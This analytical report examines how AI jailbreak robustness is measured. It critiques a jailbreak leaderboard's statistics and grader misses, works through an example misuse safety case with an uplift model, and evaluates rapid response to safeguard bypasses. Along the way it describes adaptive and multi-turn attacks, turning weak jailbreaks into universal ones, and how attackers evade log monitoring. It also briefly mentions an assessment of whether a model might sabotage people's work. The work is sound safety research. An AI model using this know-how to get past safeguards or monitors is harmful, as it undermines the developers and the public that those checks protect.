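4. FAR.AI doesn't publish the price per attempt. If every combination gets the full test, the attacker makes 334 × 103 attempts, or about 34,400, and a total of $14,200 implies a price of about 41 cents.

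The figure is the same $14,200 wherever FAR.AI found nothing, which was the result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It is also the same for the attacker who screens combinations first and for a "blind" one who gives every combination the full test.

These cases should have different bounds. Screening reduced the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak for Gemini from $3,300 to $307. Prices per attempt also differ. FAR.AI's random search on Grok found 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, for a total of about $3,650. It took at least 40,000 attempts, so the average cost per attempt was at most about 9 cents.

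FAR.AI doesn't explain why the bound is the same for every model, but its sensitivity analysis suggests a reason. When FAR.AI varied the screen's length from one request to 30, the bound stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. If nearly every combination had failed the screen, as one would expect for the strongest models, the bound should have risen about thirtyfold. The calculation therefore seems to assume that nearly every combination gets the full test, at the same price for all models.

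An attacker who screens would make only about eight attempts on most combinations. If each attempt costs 41 cents, the bound would be 334 × 8 × $0.41, or about $1,100. For Grok in biology, where an attempt costs 9 cents, it would be about $240.

The "gap of more than a hundredfold" in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), depends on this, but the ranking of the models doesn't, because FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in two of them and none in the others. The true gap may be that large or larger, but the null results don't establish it.

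### What the bound does not cover

Even with the right price, the bound applies only to the average cost of a successful attack. If 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal, about one attacker in ten will succeed before spending a tenth of that average, and half will succeed before spending 70% of it. So Timm and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that they are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k".

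The bound also applies to random draws from one pool. If 0.3% of the pool's more than 100 million combinations were universal jailbreaks, it would contain about 300,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still have a 5% chance of missing them all.

An experienced attacker wouldn't choose combinations at random. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's 500 failures against each of the stronger models are therefore better evidence about skilled attackers than the 1,000 random failures. But one person chose all 500 combinations, spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any model.

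FAR.AI notes that the adaptive attacks it left out can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with null results.

Cisco, a network equipment company, compared single-message attacks with adaptive conversations on 15 other models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that single messages got past Claude models in a low single-digit percentage of cases, while attackers who could adapt over a conversation succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. The ranking of the models also changed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single messages but was the most robust in conversations, where about 8% of attacks succeeded. Cisco wasn't counting universal jailbreaks, so these rates can't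 correct FAR.AI's results, but they are a reason not to assume that a ranking based on fixed attacks would hold against adaptive ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weaken under sustained pressure, based on a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan.

### Successes that the grader misses

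Testers can also get harmful answers without knowing it. FAR.AI's automatic grader missed 23.6% of successes. Those misses would only modestly change a bound on the share of requests a model answers, but they matter much more for universal jailbreaks, because a combination must succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests to qualify.

Suppose the grader misses successes at random. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would score about 57% and almost never reach the threshold. To score 75%, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes. Even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and reach the threshold less than one time in ten.

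The grader's misses are probably not random, and it did record ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but the misses are still a reason to doubt the null results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology. The grader may also miss more in practice than the 23.6% suggests, because FAR.AI gave its reviewers about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers for Grok and Gemini, whereas most tests produce far more unflagged ones.

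All the successful jailbreaks that the grader missed came from those two companies' models. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers and found no jailbreaks, so they couldn't measure how often the grader misses one in models like these. But by the rule of three, finding none in 200 implies that no more than about 1.5% of the answers in those runs were jailbreaks. Any developer that reports a null result could have people read a random sample of the answers its grader passed.

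The choice of grader can determine whether a test produces a null result. Biroli had two automatic graders judge identical outputs, and one flagged 4.4% as harmful while the other flagged 0.3%. At those rates, the first grader would report about 13 successes in 300 independent attempts, while the second would have a 41% chance of reporting none.

Human reviewers who didn't know the graders' verdicts agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of those from the second, stricter grader. They also judged harmful about 3% of the outputs that both graders had passed (uncertainty range 1% to 9%). Both graders had passed more than 95% of all outputs, so together they probably missed more harmful answers than they caught.

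### Adding what people already believed

Bayesian methods use both the test result and what people believed before the test, which a confidence bound leaves out. A reviewer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possibility before seeing the result, and multiplies each probability by how likely the result would be if that possibility were true.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that FAR.AI's pool contains no universal jailbreaks for a model, and a 50% chance that a certain share of the pool is universal jailbreaks. The table shows what the reviewer should believe after 1,000 random draws from the pool all fail, assuming a perfect grader.

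| Share of the pool that may be universal | Chance that 1,000 draws miss them all | Updated belief that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 53% |

The null result nearly rules out common jailbreaks, but it is very weak evidence against rare ones. It is even weaker evidence against attacks outside the pool, because FAR.AI could have found nothing whether or not those attacks work.

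If the question is whether a universal jailbreak of any kind exists, a 50% prior is too generous to the developer. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports a 100% success rate across the systems tested. Suppose a reviewer is therefore 95% sure that one exists for Fable 5, and thinks a test like FAR.AI's would have a 20% chance of finding it. After the null result, the reviewer should still be about 94% sure.

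A developer will usually want a more favourable prior. Anthropic and OpenAI could point out that FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That record deserves some weight, but new versions can be worse. For example, random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

A favourable prior can also make the upper bound depend more on the developer's assumptions than on the tests. Suppose a developer expects about one combination in 10,000 to be universal and uses a beta distribution as its prior. This can have the same effect as 10,000 earlier draws without a success. Adding this prior to FAR.AI's 1,000 real draws lowers the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.03%, but ten of every eleven draws behind the lower figure come from the prior.

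Safety engineers can limit this effect with *conservative Bayesian inference*. They ask the developer only for a belief that it can defend, and then use the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the developer can defend being 80% sure that no more than one combination in 10,000 is universal. In the least favourable prior, that 80% sits exactly at one in 10,000, because any lower rate would make the null result more likely. The other 20% sits just above whatever limit the developer wants to claim. After 1,000 draws without a success, the developer can be:

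- 80% sure that no more than one combination in 10,000 is universal.
- 91% sure that no more than one in 1,000 is universal.
- 99% sure that no more than three in 1,000 are universal.

The first figure is still 80%, and further null results wouldn't change it, because both parts of the prior put the rate at almost the same value and so predict a null result equally well. A null result combined with a favourable prior belief can therefore justify more confidence in a weaker claim, but not in the original belief. A regulator that requires 90% confidence could accept the claim about one in 1,000 but would have to reject the claim about one in 10,000, unless the developer brought other evidence for it.

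### Wording the result

"We are 95% confident that our model resists jailbreaks" has a number in it but is no easier to test than "our model is robust to misuse". A developer should say what the confidence applies to, and state the attacker's chance of success within a given budget instead of an average cost. If 0.3% of combinations are universal, someone who tries 100 at random has about a 26% chance of finding at least one. FAR.AI could report its null result for Fable 5 in biology like this:

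> With 95% confidence, an attacker who has our tools and tries 100 randomly drawn combinations of our 67 techniques has at most a 26% chance of finding one that our grader would count as universal for biological requests. This result applies to fixed combinations used against Claude Fable 5 as Anthropic served it in the week of 13 July 2026. It does not cover attacks that adapt to the model's answers, combinations chosen by an expert, attacks on agents that use tools, or techniques not on our list.

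To reduce the 26% to 1% at the same confidence level, FAR.AI would have to draw about 30,000 random combinations without finding a universal jailbreak.

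## A worked safety case: from attacker effort to risk

A developer that wants to show it has kept risk within a limit has to turn its red-team results into an estimate of harm. The most complete published attempt is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, from May 2025. Their hypothetical developer measures how much time the safeguards add to an attack, then estimates how many attackers would still succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute, where three of the six authors worked, describes this as one of several routes a developer could take.

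The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The developer sets this limit itself by putting numbers on the risk levels in its policy. It wants the assistant with safeguards to be about as risky as a less capable one without them.

The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An *attempt* is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, because the paper assumes that nobody could cause large-scale harm this way in less time.

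### Measuring the evasion cost

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm, in the proportions an attacker would need. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests.

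Each red teamer tries to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores what they submit and tells them the score. Each person's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled against how long they spent getting past the safeguards (the *evasion cost*). A real novice would need the answers in a particular order and would have no grader, so both rules make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is the right direction for a safety case to err.

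The developer tests account bans separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results become noisier. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts but see a notice whenever they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by getting past the identity checks and opening new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that testers can't legally try. For example, if a red teamer fulfils 30 requests in 40 hours and would have lost four accounts, and the second team needs 10 hours to replace an account, the developer records 80 hours.

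The patching schedule also needs to change for the test, because a red teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next daily patch. The experts in the example judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative, but that is true only if the experts are right. A novice who could use ten answers a day would do better against the real service than the red team did in the test.

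Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. This step is weak because a red team may work for a few weeks, while some attempts last a year. Clymer and colleagues consider the extrapolation difficult and prefer tests that continue for as long as the assistant is on sale. If the red team fulfils no requests, the developer has no curve to extend, only a lower limit on the time those testers would have needed.

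### The uplift model

Some developers could stop there. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant's help would save, a novice is better off without it. When the result is less clear, the developer puts the evasion cost into an *uplift model*, a set of equations that estimates the harm the assistant adds in a year. The uplift U is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

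U = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk has the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts a year.
- D is the expected damage from an attempt that succeeds.
- t is how long an attempt lasts.
- f(t) is the distribution of those lengths, which depends on how long novices are willing to keep going.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. It has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an unguarded assistant and p_post with a guarded one.

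The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage a year.

Nobody can observe p_post directly, so the developer derives it from p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is how many requests a novice makes per month with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. If Q is 60, a novice with an unguarded assistant makes 90 requests in a month and a half. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another month and a half, a novice with the guarded assistant needs three months to get equally far, so p_post(3) = p_pre(1.5).

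In this model, safeguards only slow attackers down. Once a novice gets an answer, it is as good as one from the assistant without safeguards, which fits Zhu and colleagues' advice not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

The red team supplies only E(r). Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none by judgement, and they estimate p_pre and Q with the help of tests on the unguarded assistant.

The printed equation for R(none) uses p_pre instead of p_none, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines p_none but never uses it in an equation. Using p_pre means subtracting the risk of the unguarded assistant from that of the guarded one, so the uplift could never be above zero and even useless safeguards would pass. p_pre would be correct only if everyone already had an equally capable assistant without safeguards.

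### An example with numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Novices make ten attempts a year, and D is 1, so the uplift is the number of extra successful attacks a year. The developer's limit is 0.03, or one extra attack every 33 years.

With an unguarded assistant, the chance of success is zero after half a month, 0.002 after one month, 0.004 after one and a half, 0.01 after three, 0.025 after six and 0.05 after twelve. The red team finds that evading the safeguards doubles the time a novice needs. A novice who spends three months evading them therefore has the same chance of success as one who spends one and a half months with an unguarded assistant.

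| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

With only three lengths, the integral becomes a sum:

R(none) = 10 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.013

R(pre) = 10 × (0.6 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.092

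R(post) = 10 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.025) = 0.037

Without safeguards, the uplift is 0.092 − 0.013 = 0.079, or one extra attack about every 13 years, which is well over the limit. With safeguards, it is 0.037 − 0.013 = 0.024, or one every 42 years, and the developer may release the assistant.

The safeguards completely stop the 60% of novices who give up after a month. Of the remaining risk of 0.024, the 10% of novices who persist for a year account for 0.015, so a developer who wanted to lower the risk further would have to focus mostly on them.

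### Where the case fails

If a novice works 160 hours a month, doubling the time means that the safeguards add 160 hours for every 60 requests, or 2 hours 40 minutes per request. The next table varies that figure, assuming that p_pre rises linearly between the values given above.

| Evasion time per request | Total time multiplied by | Success after 1, 3 and 12 months | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
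| None | 1 | 0.002, 0.010, 0.050 | 0.079 |
| 1 h 20 min | 1.5 | 0.0007, 0.006, 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 2 h 40 min | 2 | 0, 0.004, 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 5 h 20 min | 3 | 0, 0.002, 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 8 h | 4 | 0, 0.001, 0.010 | 0 |

The uplift crosses 0.03 when the safeguards multiply the time by about 1.8, adding about 2 hours 10 minutes per request. The safety case fails if the red team overestimated this added time by a little more than half an hour per request.

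At eight hours per request, the guarded assistant is no more useful to novices than having no assistant. Above that, the equations give a negative uplift, as if the safeguards were preventing attacks that would have happened without AI. This is because the paper assumes that novices keep using the assistant however slow it becomes, though real novices could give up on it. In the calculation, a developer should therefore never let p_post fall below p_none.

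The table also assumes that every request takes equally long, but a universal jailbreak takes almost no effort to reuse. If a novice finds one after a month's work and the developer never blocks it, someone who persists for a year still gets eleven months of full help, and the uplift is 0.051. The search would have to take nearly 400 hours for the safety case to pass.

Averages can also hide a failure. Suppose the safeguards add no time for half of novices and triple the time for the other half. The average time still doubles, which would suggest an uplift of 0.024. But the uplift is 0.079 for the first half and 0.008 for the second, so the true figure is about 0.044. Clymer and colleagues keep the whole distribution of evasion times for E(r), which would reveal this, although they write their equation for p_post as if E(r) were a single number.

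Errors in the experts' estimates matter just as much. The case fails if the true number of attempts, or the damage from each success, exceeds their estimate by more than 25%. It also fails if 15% of attempts, rather than 10%, last a year and fewer last only a month.

The paper lists six assumptions behind the model and concedes that some are false, but says a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts. But an assistant that makes an attack look feasible might inspire people who would otherwise never have tried. If it raised the number of attempts from 10 to 12, R(post) would be 0.044 and the uplift 0.031, which is over the limit. The developer would need a separate a for each scenario, because entering 12 in both also raises the risk without the assistant and gives an uplift of only 0.029.

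*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a later model of cyber misuse that does allow for this. The model includes increases in the number of attacks and the value of the victims attackers can reach, as well as in attackers' chance of success, but it therefore requires experts to estimate more numbers.

### The claim tree

The calculation is only part of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues set out the whole argument as a tree of claims, with the smallest claims as its "leaves". Ten of the leaves address whether to trust the calculation and the developer's promises.

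| Leaf claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| C1: The assistant can raise this class of risk above the limit only through the path tested | Expert assessment of capability tests |
| C2.1: The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | The developer's own procedures |
| C2.2.1.2: The requests represent what novices would ask | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.1.3: The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the real ones | Comparison of the two, and expert assessment of how many answers a day help a novice |
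| C2.2.1.4: Red teamers are abler than novices, with enough resources and motivation | Facts about their hiring, pay and access |
| C2.2.1.5: The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasoning from published research |
| C2.2.2: The developer has not overstated the time that bans cost | The second red team's results, adjusted by expert assessment |
| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate the current risk | Expert assessment |
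| C2.2.4: It does not understate the risk if the safeguards suddenly stop working | Expert assessment |
| C3: The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Six of the ten cite expert assessment, and three of those cite nothing else. Only C1 and C2.2.2 cite tests that the developer ran.

The curves from the main red-team test appear under none of these ten leaves. They belong under an eleventh, C2.3, which states that the estimated risk is below the limit. The paper's only support for C2.3 is the remark that it follows from the definition of the limit. But the definition doesn't determine whether the uplift is 0.024 or 0.042, so a real case would have to cite the curves and the calculation under C2.3.

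"Expert assessment" is a placeholder in an example, and a reviewer of a real case should expect more. For C2.2.3, the developer could say who the experts were and what share of attempts each estimated would last a year. If the estimates ran from 5% to 20%, the reviewer would know that the experts disagreed about whether the assistant should be released, even if they had all signed the same assessment.

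### How doubt adds up

The developer's argument depends on all ten leaves being true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The doubts probably aren't independent, but the reviewer can still set a lower limit on the chance that all ten leaves are true. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the ten doubts, 10 × 5% = 50%, so the chance that all are true is at least 50%. That chance ranges from 50%, if no two leaves can be false together, to 95%, if the leaves are either all true or all false.

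Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to a seven-component part of another safety case, which argues that a model can't help with cyberattacks. To be 95% sure of that part's conclusion, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each component. The researchers expected this to be extremely difficult. With ten leaves, the reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

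If a leaf is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. The 60% is therefore not the chance that the assistant is safe enough. For example, the uplift might be below 0.03 even if the requests represent novices' questions badly.

The 60% measures how far a reviewer should trust the argument for the risk estimate of 0.024. A reviewer can combine the two numbers by assuming an uplift for the case where the argument fails. If the safeguards would then be worthless, the uplift in that case would be 0.079, and the expected uplift would be 0.6 × 0.024 + 0.4 × 0.079 = 0.046, which is over the limit. To bring it down to 0.03, the reviewer would have to be 89% sure of the whole argument, or nearly 99% sure of each leaf if the doubts are independent.

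Confidence calculations of this kind are unpopular with the people who might use them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. One problem is that a developer can lower its score by improving its argument, for example by splitting a vague claim into three precise ones and admitting a little doubt about each. The inventors of the method Barrett and colleagues used advise against taking its absolute figures seriously. They recommend using it to compare versions of an argument or to decide which doubt to work on first.

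The 60% figure also assumes that the leaves are independent. If the same few experts stand behind six of them, one misjudgement about how novices work could undermine several at once. This overlap would make 60% too low, but it would also make one leaf less of a check on another, so the reviewer would have less reason to start from 95%.

Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the human experts with language models that estimate each probability in a structured survey. A reviewer could then check the estimates more easily by repeating the survey and reading the reasoning behind every figure, though consistent estimates can still be wrong.

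### Caveats and criticism

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. The invented case above is sensitive in this way, because an error of 25% in one input reverses the decision. If the uplift had been 0.0003 instead of 0.024, the inputs could have been wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision. Along with the estimate, a developer should therefore publish how wrong each input could be before the case fails. Reviewers who disagree about the release could then at least find out which input they disagree about.

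The usual remedy for uncertainty is to choose cautious inputs, but the paper warns that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden developers for no reason. Suppose the experts in the example raise the number of attempts, the damage and every chance of success by half, to be safe. The estimated uplift is multiplied by 1.5 three times and rises from 0.024 to 0.081, which is more than their best estimate for the assistant with no safeguards.

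The cautious estimate is also sometimes the lower one. Overstating how often novices succeed without the assistant makes the uplift look smaller. If their chance of success after a year is 0.003 instead of 0.01, the uplift is 0.031 and the case fails. Experts who raise every probability may think they are being careful, but they make this error larger.

Many paths may also lead to the same kind of harm, and no set of requests can then represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a path that is unusually easy or close to harmless work, assuming that safeguards that work on that path will work on the others. They want evidence or expert judgement to support this assumption. It does need evidence, because Grok 4.5's safeguards held up much better in biology than in other domains in FAR.AI's test. The safety case also doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days,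 because the developer would have no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave those harms for future work.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper by three safety researchers at the University of York, criticises safety cases that cover only a system's release or say little about its development, and names this one among them. The paper argues that engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash when they tested it. An AI developer could similarly remove dangerous material from the training data. Clymer and colleagues mention this in an appendix, but their case doesn't rely on it. Removing the material would lower p_pre in the uplift model, and the case would then depend less on safeguards that attackers can study. The criticism is fair as advice to developers, but it is less of an objection to the calculation, since someone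 deciding on a release still needs an estimate of the risk at that point.

The York paper also reports an objection that Ryan Greenblatt made in 2025 on the blog of Redwood Research, where Clymer worked. Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A developer who agreed could still use the uplift model and publish the estimate of 0.024, the range around it and the red team's curves, without arguing that together they show the system is safe.

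At least one developer, Anthropic, has been wary of the term "safety case". It chose a weaker term for its 60-page assessment of a different danger, that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the company explains that the field has not reached the level of rigour that "safety case" implies.

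## Rapid response in place of proven robustness

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a promise that if risk starts to rise after release, the developer will correct it within a month. This allows the developer to admit that somebody may break its safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument when the US government ordered it to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company expected people to find some jailbreaks, so it had combined its safeguards with monitoring "to quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks".

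The argument is that a developer need not show that its safeguards will hold if it can show that it will notice a failure and correct it before serious harm follows. It has five premises:

1. The developer can see the misuse.
2. It notices the misuse soon after it begins.
3. Its fix also stops variations of the jailbreak it found.
4. It can withdraw access if it has no fix.
5. The attacker needs more time to cause harm than the developer needs to respond.

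The last premise can be written as an inequality:

time to detect + time to correct < time the attacker needs

### Fixing a family of jailbreaks from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach after seeing others publicly break new defences within hours of release. To test whether a fix generalises, they showed the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per strategy to imitate the example with other harmful requests, and the researchers used the results to retrain a classifier that screens users' messages.

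Averaged over three models, the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions that the classifier had never seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The classifier blocked harmless requests only slightly more often than before. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

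The researchers chose the altered versions themselves, so nobody studied the repaired classifier to find a way past it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may be able to design jailbreaks around the response. The researchers also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, and in the experiment another language model did this. The study is good evidence that a developer can block close variants of a jailbreak it knows about, but it doesn't test whether the developer would discover the jailbreak in the first place.

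Later tests suggest the results depend on the attack. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), filters learned to stop jailbreaks they had not seen, but they learned more slowly from complex ones and often remained less reliable at blocking them.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company where some of them work. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. For the six threats the paper describes in detail, an update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The one failure was an attack in a language for which the system's models wrote poor training data.

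Those hours exclude most of the detection time. Sangfor's system starts only after staff have confirmed a threat and collected at least 30 examples, and a careful attacker may never leave that many.

The fixes also didn't carry over well from one kind of attack to another. Ming and colleagues scored the filter out of 100, counting both the attacks it missed and the harmless messages it blocked. Against the last of the six threats, the filter scored 58 before any updates, 69 after five updates aimed at the other threats, and 97 after an update aimed at the last one.

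A developer therefore has to expect further jailbreaks, and how often they appear matters as much as how fast the developer responds. Suppose the developer takes 10 days to detect and fix a universal jailbreak, and attackers then need 90 days to find the next one. The safeguards are broken 10% of the time (10/100). If attackers need only five days, the safeguards are broken 67% of the time (10/15) with the same response time. Attackers who save up several jailbreaks and use them one after another could keep the safeguards broken all the time.

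A developer can make a fix cover more variations by blocking more broadly, but this also affects legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update, about two months after the model's release, cut handoffs of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of the questions handed off before the update were everyday ones about health or schoolwork.

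Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to test patching separately when red teamers rarely find a jailbreak. Each time they find one, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different red teamer, who continues from there while the developer patches as usual. One discovery then provides many trials of the patching process.

Suppose 20 red teamers each receive a different variation of the same jailbreak, and three can still get harmful answers after the patch. The estimated failure rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. But this tests the patch for only one jailbreak, so the developer would have to repeat the test with other jailbreaks before claiming that its patches usually work.

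### Noticing the misuse

A developer can learn about a jailbreak from its own logs or from other people. Logs work best when an attacker needs many exchanges. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of flagging each harmful exchange, independently of the others. An attacker who needs 60 exchanges has about a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95^60), while one who needs three has about an 86% chance. Real exchanges are not independent, because a jailbreak that deceives the monitor once will often deceive it again, so the true chance of finishing 60 exchanges unnoticed is probably higher.

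Rapid response also requires the developer to keep logs. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could research jailbreaks, and said this had real drawbacks with customers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use the next version, Fable 5.1, with no data retention until a new system was ready. The new system will store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and Anthropic says it will still be excellent at preventing misuse. Until then, Anthropic can't search those customers' past conversations for a jailbreak it has just learned about.

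The suspension of Fable 5 is a rare public example of a response to a safeguard bypass. Nothing in Anthropic's published account suggests that its monitoring noticed the bypass before Amazon's researchers reported it, though Anthropic considers the behaviour harmless, so its monitoring may not have been looking for it. The company had a new classifier ready 18 days after the government's order. This is only one case, and Anthropic was under great pressure and had help from Amazon and the government.

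Anthropic later said in its June post that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The post commits Anthropic to these procedures but doesn't report what share of successful jailbreaks it detects or how long detection takes.

Account bans are weak evidence for a similar reason. If a developer reports that it banned 400 accounts for seeking help with weapons, readers learn that it catches some misuse, but not whether 450 people tried or 40,000. An increase in bans could mean better detection or more attempts.

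Bounties can bring in jailbreaks that monitoring misses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs continuously, and one of its aims is to test whether the company's monitoring detects vulnerabilities. If Anthropic published how many successful jailbreaks its monitoring had detected before participants reported them, outsiders could roughly estimate the detection rate.

The size of the reward matters too. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice could pay. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The novices in the safety case have up to $30,000, so some could outbid that reward.

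In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that many outsiders have no good way to report the jailbreaks they find. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

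Even the companies that offer bounties impose confidentiality terms that many researchers dislike. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose them without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep dangerous details secret, but they fear that such terms will lead some people to publish or sell jailbreaks instead of reporting them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers, so he has a stake in the issue but also first-hand experience of how developers treat reports.

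A developer also has a reason to act on reports of weak jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. A developer that waits for a report of a universal jailbreak may give attackers time to build one from a weak jailbreak that was already reported.

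### Three months against one

To find out how much time a developer has to respond, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden failure of all its safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, and the assistant then helps as much as it would without safeguards. A novice who is partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster rate. The researchers ran the simulation many times and recorded how the expected harm per year changed.

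With the example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit. The developer had promised to correct a dangerous release within one month, so it could restrict access in time even if it found no fix. But the one-month deadline is an arbitrary placeholder, and the three-month figure comes from invented inputs to the uplift model.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the month that the safety case allows for a correction begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk. If the correction takes the full month, the developer has at most two months to notice the problem. A jailbreak that circulates for ten weeks before anyone at the company hears of it would then be corrected too late.

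Stronger safeguards also give the developer more time to respond when they fail, because the risk starts further below the limit. In the invented example in the previous section, the guarded assistant adds 0.024 successful attacks a year, the unguarded one adds 0.079, and the limit is 0.03. After a universal jailbreak, the risk has to rise only 11% of the way from the guarded level to the unguarded one before it crosses the limit. If the safeguards had held the guarded level to 0.003, the risk would have to rise 36% of the way.

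The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they do. This may be too optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. But they would be starting from nothing, so most of their effect on the risk would come later. The paper's outline of the program also appears to count twice the progress a novice made before the jailbreak. That would make the simulated risk rise too early, which may partly offset the optimistic assumption.

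Withdrawing access is the part of the response with the best evidence. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order, although it said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. But the order left it no choice, and a company that must decide for itself whether to disappoint its customers may take longer. If it hasn't settled in advance who can make that decision, arguing over it could use up the time the simulation allows. Withdrawal also doesn't take back answers that attackers have already saved.

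### Where rapid response is not enough

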